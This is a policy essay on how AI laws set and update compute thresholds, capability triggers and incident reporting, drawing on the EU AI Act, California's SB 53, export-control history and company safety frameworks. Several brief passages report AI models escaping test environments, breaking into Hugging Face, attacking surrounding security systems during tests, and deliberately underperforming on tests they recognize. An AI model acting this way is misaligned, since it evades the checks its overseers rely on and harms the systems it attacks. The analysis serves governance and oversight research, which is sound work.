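California avoids part of the problem by regulating the developer. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. An EU amendment could do something similar, though it would bring more ordinary laboratory work under the Act. Limiting the amendment to tests in which a company deliberately gives a model internet access would cover less of that work, but it would miss escapes from environments that were supposed to be sealed.

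### Precise and broad categories

When a rule applies to a precise category, a company can tell in advance whether it is covered, and a regulator can prove a breach quickly. But a precise category can become obsolete. A tax on tape recorders, for example, is easy to collect but stops raising money when people no longer buy them. A broad category lasts longer, but the regulator has to argue in each case that it applies, which lengthens the proceedings. Meyers and colleagues, who favor neutral rules, acknowledge that specific wording can stop companies from gaming a law, and that general rules can be harder for small companies to apply. Judges may also refuse to enforce vague terms, as Mehta did when he rejected a general ban on circumvention in the Google search case.

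The EU's AI Act defines AI systems broadly, by features such as autonomy and the ability to infer outputs from inputs, and the Commission publishes more specific guidelines that it can revise. This works as long as the underlying category still makes sense. But guidelines can only explain the law, not add new duties to it, so the Commission could not have used them to create the chapter on general-purpose models.

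Legislators can write laws against harm very broadly, because a court will apply them to a particular injury. A ban on reckless damage to other people's computers could cover a released product, an internal tool and an escaped test model. Duties to test or report before any harm occurs need more precise categories, or developers will not know what they must do. Some of those categories will go out of date within a few years, so legislators also have to specify who can replace them and how quickly.

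## Numerical thresholds and how they age

Legislators can make a category precise by using a number. With a compute threshold, for example, legal duties apply above a set amount of training computation. But the relation between computation and capability keeps changing, while the threshold stays the same until someone amends it. The two thresholds that matter most today, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, both date from 2023.

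### Why legislators count training computation

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the arithmetic operations needed for training with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A company chooses both numbers before it starts training. An inspector can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of that time they spent on useful work.

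Training computation is attractive as a threshold mainly because developers can know it early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training computation with a model's test results, which developers learn only after building the model, and its number of users, which they learn only after release. Both come too late for a duty about how to train the model. The AI Act's introductory recitals similarly state that training requires "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider should be able to anticipate meeting the threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting it.

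Outsiders can also verify computation, at least in principle, because data center operators know how many chips a customer used. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many will decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

Computation is still only a proxy for danger. It does not reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for, and models for text, images and video need very different amounts of it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is more critical, calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

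### The numbers now in force

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer size | No test | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Similar, plus a disclosure statement and fees |
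| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature | The legislature, though an agency writes detailed rules |

The EU figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may consider the number of users, scalability or access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

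Under the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it does by delegated act, without a new law (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission put a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

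California gives less power to officials. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists removing that power and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Assembly amendments to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

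New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls that authority broad. But agencies generally cannot override a number in a statute, so changing the 10^26 threshold would presumably take another amendment.

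The American figure came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models above 10^26 FLOP, and it let the Secretary of Commerce replace the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any replacement took effect. California then copied the figure into a statute but left out the power to change it.

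### How the line drifts

Better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A small-scale experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) suggests a slower rate. In it, Patel and Han trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

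Part of the gap may come from scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would not show most of the effect they have at 10^25 FLOP.

The rate of progress can also change abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and lower is better. In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then,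 7.1 times as fast.

Loss falls when a developer improves its methods or uses more computation, so this is not a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. That is plausible, and the data come from one company. Even so, a formula based on the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong within months.

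Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, achieves similar capability with far less computation than the original took. New York's original RAISE Act anticipated this by counting a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if making it cost more than $5 million in computation, a figure that appears in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Under the EU guidelines, smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models. But someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts typical fine-tuning, or further training for particular tasks, at less than 1%.

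Models can also become more capable after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. California's count of training computation includes this stage, but it may make a model much more capable without using enough computation to cross the threshold.

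Computation used to run a model does not count toward a training threshold. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 5% of attempts, and a program can recognize a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, with no additional training. Repeated attempts help less when no program can check the answers, as with legal advice. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. None of the laws it reviews attaches a duty to the extra computation used to run the model.

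Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, bringing ordinary models over a threshold that once singled out the most advanced. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep", and it explains why France and Germany wanted a higher threshold.

A fixed threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time. Legislators have to keep raising it if they want to regulate only the leading models, but keep lowering it if they want to regulate every model with a particular dangerous ability. The EU's reference to "the state of the art" and California's to "the frontier" both call for raising the threshold. But if a 2023 model was dangerous enough to need testing, an equally capable model from 2026 is just as dangerous, even though better models exist, unless people have learned to defend against what it can do.

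### How fast would the number have to fall?

Suppose the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^25/*r*^*t* after *t* years. To keep covering it, legislators must divide the threshold by *r* every year.

At the low end of the published estimates, *r* is 3. After two years, the model needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a rule set at 10^25 FLOP no longer covers it. To keep covering it, the threshold would have to fall by 67% a year.

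The cost of computation suggests who else the rule would cover. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training. If it runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Threshold after two years | Yearly cut | Cost of a run at the new threshold |
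|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 67% | $1.5 million |
| 10-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 90% | $140,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 98% | $4,000 |

Plenty of start-ups could spend $1.5 million on a training run, and a student could find $4,000. Most of them would not use the best methods, so their models would be much weaker than the one the rule was meant to cover. The European Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model. If the systemic-risk threshold fell threefold each year, it would reach that level in just over four years, and every general-purpose model would then count as a systemic risk.

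The sixtyfold rate can hardly continue for long, and a $4,000 training run would not get all the gains that depend on scale. But at every rate in the table, a threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would eventually apply to more than a few large companies. *The Closing Window* also concludes that regulating AI through computation would eventually become infeasible, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

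### US limits on computer exports

The United States has already tried to keep a computing threshold current, in its export controls on powerful computers. In the 1990s the government measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, exporters needed a license to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there.

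American machines then turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and Congress tightened the rules in late 1997. Exporters had to notify the government ten days before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise that figure, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days.

President Clinton announced a notification level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, but it could not take effect until January 2000. Ordinary computers got faster during the wait. At the end of August, Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old level, which was still in force. Apple ran a television advertisement showing the computer surrounded by tanks. Congress reduced the wait to 60 days in 2000.

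| Announced | Limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, an average of about twofold a year. It stayed at 2,000 for almost four years, then went up in five steps over the next two and a half. Each increase was a response to machines that companies were already selling or about to sell.

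The measure itself was also failing. In December 2000, Congress's auditors concluded that the controls were ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a machine faster than the limit allowed. Changing the limit would not have solved that. The government kept MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to a measure that counted high-precision arithmetic and gave more weight to the vector processors in specialized supercomputers.

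That measure suited scientific simulation. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, so the government needed a different measure when it wanted to restrict China's access to AI chips in October 2022.

### Chips designed to stay below the limit

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

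In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance relative to a chip's size. The new rule covered the A800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia soon sold a slower version of the RTX 4090 in China that scored just below the 4,800 limit. For data centers it designed the H20, which scored 2,368 when the lowest relevant limit was 2,400. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but could read its memory faster than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. The department extended license requirements to the H20 in April 2025. US policy has since loosened, and in January 2026 the department began to consider sales of some more powerful chips to China case by case.

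The older computer limits became outdated mostly by accident, as desktop computers improved for customers who had nothing to do with weapons. Nvidia deliberately designed its chips around the rule. A model developer can do the same by planning a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and using the compute it saves for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. A company that needs the largest possible model is less able to do this.

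### Indexing the number

Legislators could use a formula to adjust the threshold. It could fall by a fixed percentage each year, but this fails when progress speeds up, as OpenAI's did in 2026. It could also be set relative to the largest training run so far, for example at one-tenth of its size. That keeps the number of regulated models small, but the rule soon stops covering older capabilities.

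Suppose a rule sets its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that run grows fourfold a year from 10^26 FLOP. The threshold rises from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a model with the capability that first triggered the rule then needs only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 144 times below the threshold. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which leading developers often keep secret. One company's enormous run could raise the threshold enough to exempt all its competitors.

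### Using more than one measure

A rule with several tests is harder to escape if it applies to anything that meets even one of them. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that met both of its tests, so Nvidia only had to make chips that failed one. The EU's designation power adds another way to cover a model, since the Commission can designate one that has many users even if it was trained with few FLOP.

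Proposals for international agreements already combine limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Their thresholds for total training range from 10^22 FLOP, where licensing or monitoring would start, to 10^27 FLOP, above which training would be illegal. The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests there is little agreement on how much training compute is dangerous. One proposal also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would make it harder to get around a limit on pretraining.

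*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a single score that adds the logarithms of training computation and of computation during use, each with a weight. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 100 times the normal computation per answer would score the same as one trained with 10^26 FLOP that uses the normal amount. The score addresses a gap but gives up much of what made training computation attractive, because customers decide how long a model works on a problem. A model could therefore cross the threshold after its release without the developer doing anything.

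Pretraining loss could also serve as a threshold. Because it measures a result, developers could not avoid the limit by using a more efficient algorithm. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each pause at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply, but his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that developers would then have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning. Scores are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, developers use different data and split text into tokens differently. A regulator would need its own secret test data. Loss might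 be useful as a second test beside computation, but it is not ready to replace it. Legislators can also use tests of specific abilities, such as hacking, as triggers.

### Regulating by the developer's size

The RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. The 2026 amendment replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to audit, and it does not fall when algorithms improve.

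Revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-level tests because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Headcount may make leading AI companies look small and a huge bank that is only experimenting with AI look large. SB 53 excludes such a bank by applying its heavier duties only to developers with both a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that falls short on either test avoids those duties, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no product would be exempt because it has no revenue. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in January would not meet it until the following January.

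Spending on AI development would be a better measure of size than revenue for this purpose. It would cover laboratories without a product and leave out most banks. But it would miss a company that copies a leading model cheaply, and auditors would have to decide which salaries and chip purchases count as AI development.

### Letting an agency add and remove models

An agency can correct a threshold's mistakes in both directions, by designating an efficient model that the threshold misses or exempting a large but harmless one. The EU has the fullest version of this power. Its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the law does not depend entirely on that number being right.

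The EU's record also shows that an agency may be slow to update a number even when it has a duty to. The Commission can raise the 10^25 threshold without a new law, yet it had not done so a year after two of the largest member states asked for an increase. Some hesitation is reasonable, since developers plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply. American presidents moved faster on computer exports, raising the threshold five times in two and a half years, but the industry pressed for each increase. An agency asked to lower a threshold would face industry opposition.

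Designating models one at a time is slower still if each provider contests the decision. A designation would also need to cover successor models, as a court order would. Legislators could instead have a formula update the threshold every January unless the agency published reasons for a different figure. Each training run would be subject to the threshold in force when it began. The threshold would then change even if the agency did nothing, although developers might rush to start runs in December.

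## Triggers based on measured capabilities and incidents

Compute thresholds measure the computation used to train a model. Legislators can instead tie duties to what the model can do or to harm it has already caused. They write these conditions, called adaptive triggers, into the rule in advance, and the duties change once someone finds that a model meets one.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs something to measure, someone to measure it, a threshold, a duty that applies once the threshold is reached, a deadline, and a way to reverse the trigger if the result was wrong. The table shows all six in a hypothetical rule about hacking.

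| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Whether a model can break into well-protected software without human help |
| Who measures it | A government testing body, which gets full access before the developer uses the model internally or releases it |
| Level | Working attacks on at least 5 of 20 flaws discovered after the model's training, or on one flaw that nobody knew about |
| Duty | Isolate the model, protect its weights, monitor its actions and limit its hacking functions to vetted users |
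| Time allowed | 48 hours to isolate the model; no release until the other safeguards work |
| Way back | One retest by a second laboratory within 21 days of a request; the duties stay in force meanwhile |

Suppose the testing body reports on March 1 that a model exploited 7 of the 20 flaws. The developer isolates the model by March 3. On March 5 the developer asks for a retest because three of the seven had appeared in an online forum before training ended. The second laboratory replaces those three and reports by March 26. If the model exploits none of the replacements, its score falls to 4 and the duties end.

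With only twenty tasks, the result depends a lot on chance. A model that can exploit 15% of such flaws still has a 17% chance of exploiting at least five, and one that can exploit 40% has a 5% chance of exploiting fewer than five. More tasks would reduce both errors, but suitable new flaws are scarce. The rule allows only one retest because a developer could otherwise repeat the test until the model got a low score.

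The testing body also needs a way to correct a result that missed a dangerous capability, because months after a model passes, users may discover a technique that makes it much better at hacking. The duties may also stop being useful, for example once anyone can download an equally capable model.

### Contingent legislation

Laws of this kind are much older than AI. In contingent legislation, the legislature decides in advance what will apply if a condition is met and leaves someone else to determine whether it has been met. The US Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty, but required the president to suspend this exemption for countries that charged unreasonable duties on American products. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that Congress had made the law and the president only had to find the facts.

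In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators do the same for AI. They would write a decision tree in which one set of laws takes effect if AI destroys jobs and another if it creates them. Other duties would follow a sliding scale, or start when a model reached a set level. Legislators could then act without guessing how AI will develop, and companies would know in advance which laws would apply after each development.

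Triggers partly address Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators choose the response early but wait for evidence before it applies. They still have to guess which conditions will matter. If the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had used such triggers, it probably would not have included one for general-purpose chatbots.

The condition can also go out of date. Since 1970, a US program has paid extra weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high enough. The original trigger depended on how many people were claiming regular benefits. In the recession of 1990–91 few states reached it, partly because fewer unemployed people were claiming and partly because Congress had tightened the trigger in 1981. In 1992 Congress let states use the ordinary unemployment rate instead.

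Another part of the trigger failed after 2008. It required unemployment to be higher than in the previous two years, but unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer met this test, and Congress had to let states compare against the previous three years. This trigger needed repeated changes even though unemployment is far easier to measure than the abilities of an AI model.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

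In banking, unusually fast growth in lending can trigger stricter requirements. Under the international Basel III rules, written after the 2008 financial crisis, national authorities can then make banks hold more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The authorities look at how far a country's ratio of debt to economic output has risen above its long-term trend. The guideline is no extra capital when the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend, rising linearly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. The authorities can choose another figure but have to explain it.

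Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an equivalent for AI systems that developers use internally. When capabilities rose quickly across the leading companies, each company would have to test more, undergo more audits and deploy new systems more slowly. A model's risk score would be its training computation multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. For example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach would have a risk score of 10^25. The regulator would have to respond publicly to an index of how fast these scores were rising, though it could depart from the index. A dangerous result on a single test could tighten the rules immediately.

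Some evidence suggests that the banking version works. Spain introduced an early form in 2000, and the economists Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina found in a 2017 paper that banks with larger buffers cut their lending less during the financial crisis. The buffers were still too small to prevent a European rescue of Spain's banks in 2012. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its requirement from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. The United States has never raised its requirement above zero, so a power that depends on a regulator's judgment may go unused.

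None of this is evidence about AI, and Pranav Mehta lists several differences himself. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. Those capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. If bank buffers fail, a central bank can lend money, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a model that is out of control. Banks have also manipulated their risk figures. The latest Basel rules therefore don't let a bank's own models reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation, and Mehta suggests standard scoring tables for AI for the same reason.

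The timing of bank buffers is also wrong for an AI rule, which would have to tighten overnight and could loosen slowly. Banks normally get up to a year to build up their buffers, and the authorities can release them overnight.

A lending boom eventually ends, but a model that can design a weapon can still do so when progress slows. Pranav Mehta argues that rules which relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government. Relaxing the rules makes sense for duties that depend on the pace of progress, such as how often a company must repeat its tests, but much less sense for protecting a dangerous model from theft.

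### How tests wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and OpenAI described the test in *GPT-6 Astra* as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

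In July 2025, a legal trigger set at 50% would have seemed far off, and a model would have crossed it within 14 months. A trigger is supposed to take effect when models improve, so this alone would not be a failure. But legislators could not use the same test to set a second, higher trigger for much more capable models.

Who controls the test questions also matters. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems. That access does not seem to explain GPT-5 Pro's results, since five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Still, a regulator couldn't let a company it regulates see most of the test questions.

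Coding tests have had worse problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix real software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. One task, for instance, accepted only solutions that used a function name that was not in the instructions. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers might score no higher than about 84%.

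Many models had been trained on some of the test answers, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of tasks or solutions from memory. A trigger set at a score of 90% could therefore miss a strong model and catch a weaker one that had memorized more.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the software's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A legislature that had followed OpenAI's advice in February would have needed to amend its law again in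 July.

### Naming a method for choosing tests

Legislators can avoid this by describing the capability in the statute and giving a testing body rules for choosing the tests. The rules might require the body to use secret questions that are newer than the model's training data, have independent experts check that each task is solvable, and replace a test once the best models come close to a perfect score.

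OpenAI did something similar when it assessed Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included some of the flaws in it. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

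Letting a testing body replace the test behind a trigger gives developers less certainty, because the body can tighten or loosen the rule by choosing harder or easier questions. To limit this, the body could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. If the old trigger was a score of 50%, and a model with that score gets 20% on the new test, the new trigger becomes 20%. This works only if the testing body starts before models score near the maximum on the old test.

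### Company safety frameworks

AI companies have been trying out capability triggers since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised stricter safeguards if a model gained certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

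Anthropic has never used a single score to decide whether a model crossed one of its thresholds. In October 2024 it replaced tests chosen in advance with a written case that the model was still far enough below the threshold, partly because its best tests changed so often, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In May 2025 it applied its stricter biological safeguards because it could no longer make that case. It then supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous the models were. The results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that the company has stronger models by the time they finish (Anthropic, 2026).

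OpenAI also acted on a capability it could not rule out. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and the company paused any internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security. In further tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it released Astra two days later.

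Within days, the trigger changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and approved its own safeguards, so outsiders cannot know whether a stricter judge would have agreed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being risky anyway.

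### Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the implied promise to pause on its own if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Its main reason was that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also thought one company could not achieve some of the safeguards for later levels, such as protecting its models from the most capable governments.

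Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old version distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Williams and Freund object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now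 consider such commitments worthless.

Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause that had always allowed exceptions, though Karnofsky accepts that the company gave the impression of a firmer promise. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and requires a public risk report every three to six months. It still provides for delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

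The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not reached. The old policy required extra safety arguments once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) decided its latest model had not reached this level but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. The rewrite came two weeks later and left only a much higher threshold for AI research. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so the change was probably not a reaction to that one model. But a developer that controls the wording of its policy can always remove a threshold its models are approaching, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change is a sensible correction or an evasion.

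A law would stop the developer from rewriting the trigger and would bind its competitors too, at least in the same country. But the thresholds would be just as ambiguous, and developers would have even more reason to argue that they hadn't crossed them. Independent measurement would help with both problems. So would a moderate first duty, such as isolating the model, because people are more willing to report a crossing that doesn't shut down the company.

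### The information that triggers need

Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists the report's contents: the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports would let officials count incidents but not judge what the model can do.

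Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. California may soon require more, since Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

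An incident can itself be the trigger. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its security, without first having to interpret a test score. But by then the harm has happened, and if every report brings new duties, companies have a reason not to look for incidents. US aviation encourages reporting through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI rule could similarly let a first report trigger only an investigation, and penalize only companies that hide incidents.

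Near misses provide earlier warning. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Such results show what a model tends to do, which capability tests don't measure.

Evaluators also need good access to models, partly because some models deliberately do badly on tests they recognize. Pranav Mehta suggests counting an hour of testing with full access to the model as one hour, and an hour through the public interface as 0.2. The weights are placeholders, but a rule that required a number of hours without weighting them would reward the cheapest and shallowest testing.

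Access matters most for models that only the developer uses, because no customer can report a problem with them. The EU's research exemption may also leave some of these models outside the AI Act. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish its analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significant additional risks, but a regulator would need to know before the developer started using the model.

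### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower trigger level flags more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose developers submit 210 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A high level flags 6 of the dangerous models and 4 of the 200 harmless ones. A low level flags 9 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones.

| | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 6 | 9 |
| Missed alarms | 4 | 1 |
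| False alarms | 4 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 40% | 77% |

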